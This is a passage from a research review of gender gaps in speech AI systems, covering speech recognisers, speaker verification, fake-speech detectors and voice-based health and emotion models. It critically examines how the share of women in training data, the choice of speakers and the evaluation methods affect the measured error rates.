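In calls about mergers and acquisitions, Mathur and colleagues found stronger evidence that audio widens the gap in performance between men and women. Their models predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. At three days, the score was 0.36 higher for men than for women with audio, and 0.22 higher with text. At 7 and 15 days, the audio gap was about twice the text gap. However, the calls averaged more than ten speakers, and the paper does not explain how the researchers classified a call as female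 or male.

Mathur and colleagues propose replacing audio with financial tables. On earnings calls, the gender gap was 0.21 for text with tables, compared with 0.30 for text with audio. Overall error was about the same, so removing the voice may reduce accuracy only slightly, but women's companies still got worse forecasts.

Wang and colleagues report that adversarial training reduced the gap on the 2017 calls from 0.30 in the original model to 0.19. The new model also has a different design and is more accurate overall, so the improvement may not come from adversarial training. They also tried random alterations, but reported only the overall error, not the gap. The gaps they report for the original model are identical to Sawhney and colleagues' figures, so these numbers do not independently confirm the 2021 result.

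More recent studies disagree about how much, if at all, the voice helps. In *The Sound of Risk* (2025), the acoustic model explained 15% of the variation in 30-day volatility by itself, and combining it with text and financial data worked best. The paper also warns of demographic bias because most speakers in its training data are men. By contrast, Dungrani and Dungrani (2026), in *The Acoustic Camouflage Phenomenon*, found that adding measurements of pitch, jitter and hesitation cut the share of large price falls their model caught from 66% to 47%. They suggest that media training hides executives' stress, and acknowledge that online calls also smooth the sound.

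Voice may be more useful for other tasks. *Lie to me* (2026) used audio from question-and-answer sessions to detect evasive answers, and the signal disappeared when the researchers swapped the audio between calls. Researchers have also begun to test general-purpose models on financial audio. In *MM-FinEval* (2026), the models receive a call's recording and transcript and must estimate the share's volatility over the 30 trading days before the call.

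Researchers could use newer data to test the 2021 result better. Jiang and colleagues have released 498 hours of calls by S&P 500 companies from the last quarter of 2025, labelled by company, industry and speaker's role. Researchers would have to add the speakers' genders before they could compare women and men who run similar companies.

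## What happens when researchers change the share of women in the training data?

In most of these experiments, a model does worse on the gender that is rarer in its training data. The effect is clear in models that tell speakers apart or detect fake speech. It is less consistent in speech recognition, where a model's earlier training can hide it. Balancing the data usually shrinks the gap, but some models trained this way still do much better on one gender.

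### What has to stay the same

A gap in accuracy between women and men in a finished system can come from phone lines, speaking styles or an unlucky choice of test speakers. An experiment that changes only the share of women in the training data avoids most of these problems. Every version of the model is tested on the same speakers, so even if the women among them happen to be hard to transcribe, a gap that changes from one version to the next still shows an effect of the training data.

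Changing only the share of women is difficult because either the total amount of data or the number of women has to change too, as in the ratio experiment on executives.

The number of speakers matters too, because a mixed set can easily draw on more people than a single-gender set of the same size. The women and men should also talk about similar things, or the model will learn different words from each group. Nobody in the test set should appear in the training set. Otherwise, a model trained only on women will have been trained on the voices of the test women but not the test men. Training also involves chance, so researchers need to train on each mixture several times to see how much the results vary.

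### Telling speakers apart

In *Improving fairness in speaker verification via Group-adapted Fusion Network*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained each speaker-verification model on recordings of 2,500 people and varied the ratio of women to men from 9:1 to 1:9. The number of recordings stayed between about 433,000 and 463,000.

When the training data had nine women for every man, the equal error rate (EER) was 3.52% for women and 7.22% for men. With nine men for every woman, women had the higher error by a similar margin. With equal numbers, the gap was below 0.35 percentage points. Women's voices are therefore not inherently harder for this kind of model, since men did just as badly when the training data had few of them.

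A model with four times as many weights made only about 5% fewer errors, so greater capacity did little to make up for the missing speakers. Verification depends on small differences between people of the same gender, and a model whose training data includes only 250 men probably learns little about what distinguishes one man from another.

The EER of these models for all speakers together was lowest with balanced data and rose as the ratio of women to men became more extreme. Fenu, Medda and Marras (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Speaker Recognition*, also found that balanced training sets made two kinds of model fairer while keeping them accurate.

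### Detecting fake speech

The largest experiment tested detectors that distinguish genuine speech from computer-generated speech. In *What You Train Is What You Get*, Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) used 32 methods of producing fake speech, called "attacks", such as reading text in a synthetic voice or converting one person's voice into another's. They trained a separate detector for each combination of attack and training mixture, 384 in total.

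Of the detectors, 288 used the internal representation of WavLM, a self-supervised speech model, as input, and their training data ranged from only women to only men in nine steps. The other 96 used spectrograms and were trained on only women, only men or everyone. In 31 of the 32 attacks, the gender that was rarer in training had the higher error, whether that was women or men.

The table gives the average EER of the WavLM detectors for the six mixtures between the extremes.

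| Training data | Women's EER | Men's EER |
|---|---|---|
| All women's recordings and 25% of men's | 1.21% | 3.15% |
| All women's and 50% of men's | 1.13% | 2.17% |
| All women's and 75% of men's | 1.14% | 1.57% |
| All men's and 75% of women's | 1.67% | 1.05% |
| All men's and 50% of women's | 2.32% | 1.10% |
| All men's and 25% of women's | 3.29% | 1.17% |

When the researchers kept all the men's recordings and raised the women's from 25% to 75%, the detectors' error on women's speech fell by half and their error on men's speech did not rise. If the detectors had to apply one rule to everyone, adding women should have made that rule work less well for men. The result better fits the other explanation, that the detectors had too few examples of women. However, the total amount of data also grew, and the extra data may have improved performance on men's speech enough to hide a small loss.

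The detectors trained on only women's recordings, only men's recordings, or all the recordings don't fit this pattern. Those trained on all the recordings had an EER of about 2.2% for both women and men, worse than the detectors that had only 75% of the men's or women's recordings. Women's error was 2.78% with only women's recordings but 1.21% when the researchers added a quarter of the men's. Differences this large suggest that something else changed between the two sets of runs, so comparisons are safer within each set.

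Another weakness is possible speaker overlap. Fursule and colleagues divided the recordings at random within each gender and attack, without keeping each person's recordings together, and they expect that test speakers also appear in the training data. A detector trained only on women may do better on the test women partly because its training data included those particular women. Overlap could therefore exaggerate the effect of gender, though Shen and colleagues' result makes it unlikely that overlap explains the whole effect.

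The size of the gap also depended heavily on the type of fake. Two attacks used the same speech synthesiser, YourTTS, but the average gap was 6.76 points for one and 0.03 for the other.

### Did WavLM resist balancing?

Fursule and colleagues conclude that balanced data nearly removed the gender gap for detectors using spectrograms but left most of it for those using WavLM. They suggest that WavLM's pretraining embeds gender information that later training cannot remove. The table gives the average absolute gap in equal error rate (EER) for detectors tested on the same attack they were trained on.

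| Training data | Spectrogram | WavLM |
|---|---|---|
| Only women | 0.64 points | 1.92 points |
| Only men | 0.62 points | 2.28 points |
| Everyone | 0.06 points | 0.27 points |

Balancing the data cut the gap almost as much for WavLM (86–88%) as for spectrograms (about 90%), but WavLM had a larger gap to begin with. With balanced data, its gap was still about four times the spectrograms', and the researchers counted 20 of its 32 detectors as biased, compared with 2 for spectrograms. WavLM also made more than ten times as many errors.

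The contrast is sharper for attacks the detectors had not trained on. Training on everyone's recordings instead of only women's cut the reported gap from 0.94 to 0.21 points for spectrograms, but only from 1.59 to 1.49 for WavLM. But these figures seem to be different kinds of average. According to the paper, every detector had a gap above 0.5 points in this test, so the spectrogram gaps can't average 0.21. That number is the difference between women's average error (33.16%) and men's (32.95%), in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Calculated the same way, WavLM's gap with everyone's recordings is 0.45 points instead of 1.49.

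Error rates in this test were also above 30%, compared with 50% for guessing, so none of these detectors would be much use against a new attack. The experiment shows that some gap can remain with WavLM after balancing, but it is only weak evidence that balancing works worse for WavLM than for spectrograms. It provides no evidence about the cause, because the researchers never changed WavLM's pretraining data.

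### Why moving the threshold leaves the EER unchanged

Fursule and colleagues also tried six ways of setting the detectors' thresholds after training. One of them used the correct answers for the test recordings, which no real system would have. The average gap in EER was 1.317 points with all six.

Changing a detector's threshold for women doesn't change their equal error rate (EER), because the EER is calculated at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equal, whatever threshold the detector actually uses. Suppose a detector flags any recording that scores above its threshold. For women, false alarms and misses are both 4% at a threshold of 0.6, so their EER is 4%. For men, both are 2% at 0.5, so their EER is 2%. If the detector uses 0.5 for everybody, women might get 7% false alarms and 2% misses. Giving women a threshold of 0.6 changes both to 4%, but their EER is 4% in either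 case.

To lower the EER, researchers have to change the detector's scores, for example by retraining it. The constant gap therefore follows from how the EER is defined. Thresholds can still matter to users. One of the six methods cut the average gap in false alarms from 1.52 points to 0.01 but raised the gap in the share of fakes caught from 1.24 points to 3.01.

### Recognisers trained from scratch

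Speech recognition differs because women and men say the same words, so a recogniser can learn many of them from either group. In a 2021 experiment, Garnerin and colleagues trained recognisers from scratch on LibriSpeech audiobooks, so earlier training could not affect the results. Three training sets had 3,816 chapters each, and two single-gender sets had 2,671 each. No test speaker appeared in the training data.

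| Women's share of chapters | Women's WER | Men's WER | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (smaller set) | 14.7% | 9.1% | 5.6 points |
| 30% | 10.9% | 8.3% | 2.6 points |
| 50% | 11.0% | 9.1% | 1.9 points |
| 70% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 1.3 points |
| 100% (smaller set) | 10.9% | 12.7% | −1.8 points |

The researchers were cautious about these results because the choice of speakers had a large effect. They trained two more recognisers on balanced sets of different speakers and got average word error rates (WERs) of 9.31% and 7.65%, a difference of 1.7 points with the same share of women. Retraining on one fixed set with different random starting weights made no significant difference.

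But the gap varied much less than the overall error. It was 1.9, 2.1 and 1.5 points in the three balanced sets. A better selection of speakers seems to have reduced errors for women and men alike. The gap fell from 2.6 to 1.3 points as women's share rose from 30% to 70%. That fall is more than twice the 0.6-point variation among the balanced sets, so it looks like a real effect, and the reversal between the single-gender sets is far larger. Three balanced sets are too few for a firm estimate of the noise, but the experiment supports the scarcity argument more than the paper's conclusion suggests.

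Recognisers trained on balanced data still did better on men, by roughly 2 points. A shortage of women in the training data can't explain this gap. The test set had only 40 speakers, so the women in it may by chance have been harder to transcribe.

### Fine-tuning a recogniser that has already heard women

Most developers now fine-tune an existing model, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of recordings. ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small version of Whisper in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*. They made 11 mixtures of 2,671 LibriSpeech chapters each and tested the resulting models on 17 women and 16 men.

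| Women's share in fine-tuning | Women's WER | Men's WER | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.69% | 9.07% | 2.62 points |
| 0% | 8.48% | 8.42% | 0.06 points |
| 10% | 8.15% | 9.62% | −1.47 points |
| 20% | 8.02% | 8.48% | −0.46 points |
| 30% | 9.20% | 9.99% | −0.79 points |
| 40% | 9.11% | 8.33% | 0.78 points |
| 50% | 8.50% | 8.94% | −0.44 points |
| 60% | 9.07% | 9.16% | −0.09 points |
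| 70% | 7.49% | 7.68% | −0.19 points |
| 80% | 9.59% | 10.23% | −0.64 points |
| 90% | 9.33% | 10.59% | −1.26 points |
| 100% | 7.62% | 9.51% | −1.89 points |

Fine-tuning on men alone almost eliminated the gap between women and men, whereas it should have widened the gap if the cause were simply too little training data from women. With 10% women in the fine-tuning data, the model did clearly better on women than on men. ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that the relationship is complex and that 60–70% women gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness.

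Noise is a simpler explanation for much of this. The WER rose by more than 2 points for both women and men between 70% and 80% women, and such a small change in the mixture is unlikely to be the cause. The paper reports one run per mixture, so the good result at 70% could be luck. The correlation between women's share and the gap is −0.36, which is consistent with the scarcity argument, but with only 11 mixtures it would have to be stronger than about −0.60 to be statistically significant. The number of speakers may also have varied, since the single-gender sets could draw on only about half as many people.

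Whisper's earlier training is the other reason for caution. It used about 680,000 hours of audio, more than a thousand times as much as each fine-tuning set, so even a model fine-tuned on no women had already been trained on women's speech. The fine-tuning mostly adapts the model to audiobooks, including their vocabulary and transcript format. Fine-tuning on data with no women still lowered women's WER from 11.69% to 8.48%, so many of the original errors on their speech probably had little to do with their voices.

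The researchers also checked whether the difficulty of the text or its similarity to the test material could explain the results, but both hardly differed between mixtures. They suggest that a wide range of pitches in the training data helps, and that sets with few women left the model unable to handle high voices. But in one of their examples, a set with 10% women, the model made fewer errors on women than on men. The range of pitches also changes with the share of women, so this design can't separate their effects.

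Maison and Estève (2023), in *Some voices are too common*, fine-tuned a French version of wav2vec 2.0 on four training sets, each with 50,000 recordings (about 71 hours) from Common Voice. They fixed the number of speakers at 598 in three of the sets. The fourth was a random sample of Common Voice, where most recordings with a gender label come from men.

| Fine-tuning data | Speakers | Women's WER | Men's WER |
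|---|---|---|---|
| Only women | 598 | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| Half women, half men | 598 | 17.0% | 14.6% |
| Only men | 598 | 17.7% | 14.7% |
| Random sample, mostly men | About 5,275 | 16.3% | 14.3% |

Replacing men with women narrowed the gap from 3.0 points to 1.6, but the model still did better on men even when fine-tuned on women alone. The random sample, which had nearly nine times as many speakers as the all-female set, gave women a lower word error rate. Maison and Estève conclude that people who want a fair recogniser should maximise the number of speakers before considering the demographic mix.

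### Changing the pretraining data

Maison and Estève suspect that the remaining gap comes from pretraining, because the French model had learned mostly from men's speech. Boito and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of explanation in *A Study of Gender Impact in Self-supervised Models for Speech-to-Text Systems*. They pretrained French wav2vec 2.0 models on speech from only women, only men or both, then used the models for speech recognition and translation.

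When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model for speech recognition, pretraining on a single gender gave worse overall results than pretraining on both. When they kept the pretrained model fixed and used it only to supply features, balanced pretraining was not always best. The gap between women and men changed little in either case, and every recogniser did better on women, including those pretrained only on men's speech. This is evidence against the idea that male-dominated pretraining by itself makes recognisers worse for women. But the test had only 10 speakers, and the single-gender models went through fewer training updates, which could explain their lower overall accuracy.

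The effect also depends on the task. In *Don't speak too fast*, Meng, Chou and colleagues (2021) pretrained two smaller self-supervised models on 100 hours of audiobooks, varying the speakers from all women to all men. They drew three random samples for each mixture, then trained simple classifiers on the models' output, using the same classifier training data each time. In speaker identification, accuracy on women dropped quickly as the share of men in pretraining rose, and accuracy on men dropped when women dominated the pretraining data. One of the two models showed a similar pattern in recognising individual speech sounds, while emotion recognition hardly changed.

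Meng and colleagues largely closed the gap, even for the sensitive tasks, by including 10 to 20 hours of women's speech, or 10–20% of the pretraining data. This suggests that a model needs a certain amount of speech from each group more than it needs equal shares. It also fits the difference between Shen and colleagues' results and those for recognisers, with a shortage doing most harm when the task depends on telling similar voices apart.

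### Unequal results from balanced data

Models trained on balanced data can also perform much worse for men. In *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech*, Akhaddar, Plantinga and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect the disease from recordings of a held "ah". The largest dataset had 690 samples, split evenly between women and men and between people with and without Parkinson's. With input features from WavLM, a pretrained speech model, the F1 score was 0.83 for women and 0.54 for men, and the men's result was not significantly better than chance. The pattern was the same with four other types of input.

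Although the dataset had equal numbers of women and men, the women averaged 51 years old and the men 44. In a smaller set of 452 samples in which women and men had the same average age, the scores were 0.61 and 0.52. The gap shrank from 29 points to 9, which suggests that age may have contributed to it, although the smaller amount of data could also explain the change. The researchers also trained models on one sex alone, but none did significantly better than chance on either sex, so these runs can't show whether a model trained on one sex works for the other.

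Labels can be unbalanced even when the numbers of women and men are equal. In *Emo-bias*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained 96 emotion-recognition models, one for each combination of six datasets and 16 types of input, 15 of which came from self-supervised models. Overall scores were slightly higher for women in most cases, but the gaps for individual emotions could be large. On a set of Mandarin podcasts, the F1 score for happy speech was about 0.29 higher for women, and the score for neutral speech was about 0.25 higher for men.

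The researchers compared these gaps with the mix of emotions in each gender's recordings. Models tended to recognise an emotion better for the gender that expressed it more often in the data. The correlations ranged from 0.35 to 1.00 on acted speech and from 0.22 to 0.62 on podcasts. Some of these correlations are based on very few data points, since one of the acted datasets has only four emotions.

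Such a gap can arise in two ways. The model may learn that women in the data are often happy and label female voices "happy" more readily. Or the gap may come from the F1 score, which depends on how common an emotion is. Suppose a model correctly labels 80% of happy clips and wrongly labels 10% of the others as happy, for women and men alike. If 30 of 100 women's clips are happy, it finds 24 of them and mislabels 7 others as happy, for an F1 score of 0.79. If 10 of 100 men's clips are happy, it finds 8 and mislabels 9 others, for a score of 0.59. Lin, Wu and colleagues did not separate these two effects, so their correlations may overstate how much the models learned from the mix of emotions.

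The choice of pretrained model mattered much less. For each pretrained model, the researchers measured whether its representation placed women's voices closer than men's to positive-sounding speech. This measure hardly predicted whether the finished emotion model favoured women on positive emotions. The correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.56, with no consistent direction.

In the emotion datasets, gender helps to predict the label. A classifier can exploit this with any representation that reveals the speaker's gender, as those of self-supervised models do, so replacing one such model with another changes little. This is compatible with the fake-speech experiment, in which WavLM had a larger gap than spectrograms on the same data, because the link between gender and the right answer is different there.

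In the fake-speech data, 15% of women's training recordings and 18% of men's were genuine, so knowing the speaker's gender gives a detector almost no help in spotting fakes. The detector's gender gap depends more on how clearly its input shows traces of synthesis in women's and men's voices, which can differ between WavLM and a spectrogram even when the data are balanced. To test this explanation, researchers could train the emotion models on data in which women and men express each emotion equally often. If the explanation is right, most of the gender gap on individual emotions should disappear, and any differences between pretrained models should become easier to see.

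## Which speech systems work less well for women, and which for men?

Speech recognisers make more errors on women in some languages and recordings, and more on men in others. Systems that check a speaker's identity have more often done worse for women. In one study, models that detect Parkinson's disease did much worse for men. Many of these tests include only a few dozen speakers, so some of the gaps may come from the particular people recorded.

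### Conflicting results in English

In an early study of medical dictation, Syed Mahmood Ali, a radiology resident, and colleagues trained five male and five female residents on a commercial recogniser, which then made significantly more errors on the women's speech. Diagnostic Imaging's *Gender affects speech recognition accuracy rates* suggests two possible causes, the volume and frequency of women's speech or the way the developers had tested the product, but ten speakers are too few to distinguish between them.

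*Do speech recognizers prefer female speakers?* (Adda-Decker and Lamel, 2005), a much larger comparison, found the opposite. It analysed 20 hours of broadcasts and phone calls in American English and French, and the word error rate (WER) was consistently lower for women, by 0.7 to 7% depending on the condition. It also examined 4,000 hours of training speech and found that women kept closer to standard pronunciations. Men had more repetitions and more filled pauses such as "um". These differences in how people speak could outweigh any difficulty a recogniser has with higher voices.

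*Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017) is the best-known evidence of a speech system working less well for women. Tatman checked the captions on videos in which 80 people read a list of words chosen to bring out their accents. There were eight women and eight men from each of five regions: California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland. The word error rate was significantly higher for women, with the largest differences in New Zealand and New England. The captions were not reliably better for women in any region.

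Both results could be right, because reading from a word list removes the hesitations and repetitions that make men's conversation harder to transcribe. It also removes the surrounding words, which could help a recogniser identify an unclear word. But the speakers recorded themselves, so the women and men may also have used different equipment.

Tatman tested pitch as an explanation by recording one woman and shifting her voice up and down by as much as 60 Hz. YouTube's system got only nine of 434 words wrong across the seven versions, and pitch had no significant effect. With so few errors, the test was unlikely to detect an effect even if there was one. Tatman suggests unbalanced training data as a possible cause, but could not check this because the system is proprietary.

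A follow-up study, *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017), tested YouTube's captions and Microsoft's Bing Speech on four American dialects and found no reliable gender difference in either. It included no speakers from New Zealand, where the earlier study had found one of the largest differences.

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognisers on Black and white Americans. According to Inverse's *Listen to me*, the average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Among Black speakers, it was 41% for men and 30% for women, while the rates for white men and women were closer. Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret black speakers* reports that the racial gap was larger for people who used more African American Vernacular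 English. If the Black men used more of it than the Black women, dialect would explain part of the gender gap.

In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) ran five recognisers on 10,036 utterances from 113 men and 110 women. Men again had a higher WER than women, and this held for all five recognisers, though the difference was significant only in some cases. Dropping "is" or "are", as in "she happy", raised an utterance's error rate more than shortening "test" to "tes'". The average WER for women or men therefore depends partly on which grammatical forms the speakers use.

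### Whisper and SeamlessM4T in 19 languages

Attanasio and colleagues made the broadest comparison of women and men. They tested two multilingual speech recognisers, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T, in the latest versions available in February 2024. Common Voice and Fleurs supplied recordings of sentences read aloud, and VoxPopuli supplied parliamentary speeches.

The table gives the average gap in error rate between women and men, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across languages in brackets. A positive number means a higher error rate for women.

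| Dataset | Languages in the average | Whisper | SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 19 | 1.1 (5.3) | 1.1 (3.3) |
| Fleurs | 9 | −1.0 (1.9) | −0.8 (0.7) |
| VoxPopuli | 11 | −0.1 (2.2) | −0.3 (2.2) |

Both models did better on men in Common Voice and on women in the other two datasets. In most cases, the gaps varied far more between languages than the averages suggest. For example, both models transcribed women and men about equally well in Italian but were more accurate for men in Slovak.

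The gender gap can reverse even between different recordings from the same dataset. Whisper's average gap was 1.2 points in men's favour on Common Voice's test set, but 0.7 points in women's favour on its training set. The two sets have different speakers, and Whisper may have learned from some of the recordings in the training set.

Attanasio and colleagues report that the gaps are statistically significant, but their test probably overstates the certainty. For each language, they drew 1,000 random samples of recordings and applied a t-test to the averages. Drawing more samples does not add speakers. Fleurs does not identify its speakers, so the researchers used software to group the recordings by voice and found only four men and four women in German. With groups that small, one person with a poor microphone can easily create a gap.

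### Pitch, speaking rate and vocabulary

Women's and men's pitch (F0) differed significantly in every language and dataset, and intensity and speaking rate differed in most. Attanasio and colleagues tested whether these differences explained the gender gap in performance by correlating the two across languages, separately for each model and dataset. Only four of the 18 correlations were significant, and they followed no clear pattern. For SeamlessM4T, the correlation with speaking rate was 0.62 in Fleurs and −0.51 in Common Voice.

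The strongest correlation, −0.83, was between pitch and SeamlessM4T's gender gap in error rates in VoxPopuli. If the researchers subtracted men's pitch from women's, as they did with error rates, the model tended to do relatively better on women in languages where women's voices were higher relative to men's, which is the opposite of what the common argument about women's voices predicts. In Common Voice, however, the correlations with pitch were positive for both models but not significant.

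The three measurements were also poor predictors of which individual recordings would cause errors. On average, they accounted for 3% of the variation in error rates between recordings, compared with 9% for word types, names and vocabulary density. This is good evidence that average pitch, loudness and tempo are not the main cause. It does not rule out other features of the voice, such as formants, which the researchers did not measure.

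### Can Whisper's internal states predict the gap?

Attanasio and colleagues found a stronger pattern inside Whisper. For each of the 19 languages in Common Voice, they trained probes to tell women from men using the output of the model's encoder, which converts sound into a form that the rest of the model turns into text. The better the probes did in a language, the more the gap favoured women, with a correlation of −0.65.

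With only 19 languages, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.85. The correlation probably does not arise just because Whisper handles some languages better overall, since the probes' accuracy had almost no correlation with the error rate for either women or men. One possible cause is that Whisper learned from more women's speech in some languages, which might help it both distinguish women's voices more clearly and transcribe them better. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because the company has not published the gender balance of Whisper's training data.

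The researchers suggest that making gender harder to read from the model might reduce the gap. Their correlation doesn't support this, since women did relatively better where gender was easier to read. But a correlation can't show what removing the information would do.

### Speakers labelled "Other"

Attanasio and colleagues had barely enough recordings to compare Common Voice speakers labelled "Other" with men in five languages. The number of recordings ranged from eight in Catalan to 86 in Spanish. The table gives the relative gap, where a positive number means more errors for "Other" speakers than for men.

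| Language | Speakers labelled "Other" | Whisper | SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 8 | 4.7% | 52.8% |
| German | 17 | 37.2% | 17.2% |
| English | 33 | 0.0% | 38.7% |
| Spanish | 42 | −2.0% | 11.4% |
| French | 19 | 5.2% | −0.5% |

Most of the gaps disadvantage these speakers, and several are large. The researchers call the analysis exploratory. In Catalan, a few misrecognized words in eight short recordings could produce most of the gap. The label also combines people with very different voices, including transgender women, transgender men and non-binary people.

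### When women and men read the same sentences

Common Voice contributors read different sentences, so women may happen to get harder ones. In *AfriBED*, Sikasote, Suleman and Buys (2026) avoided this problem for Bemba and Nyanja, two languages spoken in Zambia. They had 1,000 sentences translated into each language and gave the same blocks to women and men, and to native and non-native speakers. They then fine-tuned four self-supervised speech models on other recordings in each language. All four did better on men in Bemba and on women in Nyanja.

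The table gives character error rates for one of the models, the larger version of SSA-HuBERT, which was trained on speech in Sub-Saharan African languages.

| Speakers | Bemba, women | Bemba, men | Nyanja, women | Nyanja, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 15.7% | 15.5% | 24.7% | 24.9% |
| Non-native | 19.9% | 18.3% | 39.7% | 54.6% |
| All | 17.2% | 16.7% | 29.4% | 37.5% |

This model had almost no gender gap among native speakers in either language. The 8-point gap in Nyanja comes almost entirely from non-native speakers (39 men and 11 women). The non-native men's recordings averaged 13 seconds and the other three groups' about 10, although everyone read from the same set of sentences. These men may have read more slowly, paused more or left more silence at the ends. The researchers also found more noise and non-speech in the Nyanja recordings. Fluency or recording conditions are therefore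 more likely causes of this gap than men's voices.

### Separating gender from speaker and content

Researchers can also adjust for such differences statistically. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, models the probability p that a recogniser gets a word wrong or misses it:

log(p / (1 − p)) = gender effect + speaker effect + content effect

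A similar equation covers added words. The speaker effect accounts for some people being harder to transcribe than others of the same gender. Liu estimates the content effect by feeding the correct transcript into the model under test and condensing the model's internal representation of it into eight numbers.

Liu first tried the approach on simulated scores for spoken questions. Gender had no effect on these scores, but most of the women's questions were hard and most of the men's were easy. In a simple comparison, men's scores were 12% higher. After the adjustment for content, the difference was at most 0.3%.

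Liu then tested Qwen2-Audio, a speech language model (a language model that takes in speech directly), on two sets of LibriSpeech audiobooks. The table gives men's WER divided by women's, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A number below 1 means a lower error rate for men.

| Adjustment | Clearer recordings, 40 speakers | Harder recordings, 33 speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 (0.66–0.79) | 1.16 (1.09–1.24) |
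| Speaker | 0.78 (0.60–1.01) | 1.13 (0.88–1.45) |
| Speaker and content | 0.80 (0.62–1.04) | 1.02 (0.81–1.29) |

Without adjustment for speakers, the model seems clearly better on men in one set and on women in the other. Accounting for recordings that share a speaker makes the intervals roughly three times as wide or more, and neither gap remains significant. Treating every recording as independent can therefore make a gap look far more certain than it is.

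Liu concludes that the original gaps came largely from individual speakers and sentences. That is reasonable for the harder recordings, where the adjusted ratio is close to 1. For the clearer recordings, the best estimate is still 20% fewer errors for men than for women, but the interval runs from 38% fewer to 4% more, so the gap could be real or due to chance.

The LibriSpeech experiments on training composition appear to have used the same two test sets, judging by the numbers of speakers. Garnerin and colleagues' recognisers, trained on balanced data, also did better on men in a set of 40 speakers, perhaps because those women's speech is harder to transcribe. Before fine-tuning, the small version of Whisper did worse on women in a set of 17 women and 16 men, while Qwen2-Audio did worse on men in a set of 33 speakers. If these are the same 33 people, the direction of the gap depends on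 the model as well as the speakers.

*Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) audits recognisers that transcribe individual speech sounds instead of words. In three datasets, error rates were similar for women and men, and neither consistently had the higher rate. In a fourth, WAXAL, a model called ZIPA had an error rate 6.7 points higher for women, the only significant gender difference in the audit.

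### Recognising who is speaking

Speaker verification systems more consistently work less well for women. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (Hutiri and Ding, 2022) describes a 2013 competition in which all 12 systems did worse on women. The error rate for women was on average 49% higher than for men, in relative terms. The organisers attributed the gap solely to the training data, which had two men for every woman.

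Hutiri and Ding tested two neural networks trained on clips of 5,994 celebrities, 61% of them men. The test clips came from VoxCeleb 1, a collection of YouTube recordings of 1,251 other celebrities. They scored each group with a cost that penalises accepted impostors much more than rejected genuine speakers:

cost = 0.05 × share of genuine speakers rejected + 0.95 × share of impostors accepted

The system used the same acceptance threshold for everyone, chosen to minimise the overall cost. Women of every nationality studied except American had a higher cost than average. For Indian women, the system accepted impostors 13 times as often as average and rejected genuine speakers 1.3 times as often. An Indian woman would therefore face a much greater risk of someone else getting into her account. Some groups, including Irish, Italian and German women, were very small, so their results are unreliable.

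Part of the gap comes from using one threshold for everyone. On average, women's cost was 1.37 times what it would have been with a threshold chosen for their own group, compared with 1.09 times for men. Separate equal error rates for women and men would not show this problem.

A shared threshold does the most harm if the system represents women's voices as more alike than men's, because a female impostor then scores closer to the real speaker. Kathiresan, Verma and Dellwo (2021) found a pattern like this on a two-dimensional map of one system's voice representations, where women's voices covered an area of 49 and men's an area of 136. They suggest that developers may have built the technology mainly around male voices, or that men's voices may vary more. The map is weak evidence because t-SNE, the method that produced it, distorts distances. Shen and colleagues' experiment supports the first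 explanation, since men had the higher error when most of the training data came from women.

In a related task, picking the right speaker from a list, systems were more accurate for women than for men. *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested one commercial system and five research models on recordings of 150 women and 150 men holding an "aah". The two groups had the same racial mix and nearly the same average age. Accuracy was 3.67 points higher for women, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.23 to 11.57.

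This does not contradict Hutiri and Ding's result, because the research models were trained on equal numbers of women and men, and picking the closest match from a list requires no threshold. The recordings also contained no words or accents. The significance tests compared five rounds of testing on the same 300 people, so they do not show how much the gap would change with other speakers.

### Health screening and the results by task

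Voice-based health screening can also work less well for men. Akhaddar and colleagues' models for detecting Parkinson's disease had lower F1 scores for men than for women. Because the F1 score combines missed cases with false alarms, this result does not show whether men with the disease would miss treatment or healthy men would have unnecessary tests.

The table compares these results with the earlier ones on French broadcasts, fake speech and emotion. Gaps are absolute unless marked as relative. Because the tasks use different measures, a larger number in one row does not necessarily mean a more serious problem.

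| Task | Study | System and data | Gap | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Adda-Decker and Lamel, 2005 | English and French recognisers, broadcasts and phone calls | WER 0.7–7% lower for women | Men |
| Speech recognition | Tatman, 2017 | YouTube captions, word lists | Significant in 80 speakers | Women |
| Speech recognition | Tatman and Kasten, 2017 | YouTube captions and Bing Speech, American English | No reliable gap | Neither |
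| Speech recognition | Garnerin and colleagues, 2019 | French recogniser, broadcasts | 8.6 points in WER | Women |
| Speech recognition | Koenecke and colleagues, 2020 | Five commercial recognisers, Black Americans | 11 points in WER | Men |
| Speech recognition | Attanasio and colleagues, 2024 | Whisper, Common Voice | 1.1 points on average | Women, but varies by language |
| Speech recognition | Attanasio and colleagues, 2024 | Whisper, Fleurs | 1.0 point on average | Men, but varies by language |
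| Speech recognition | Liu, 2026 | Qwen2-Audio, clearer audiobooks | 1.3 points in WER, not significant after adjustment | Women |
| Speech recognition | Liu, 2026 | Qwen2-Audio, harder audiobooks | 1.0 point in WER, not significant after adjustment | Men |
| Speech recognition | Sikasote and colleagues, 2026 | SSA-HuBERT, Bemba | 0.4 points in character error rate | Women |
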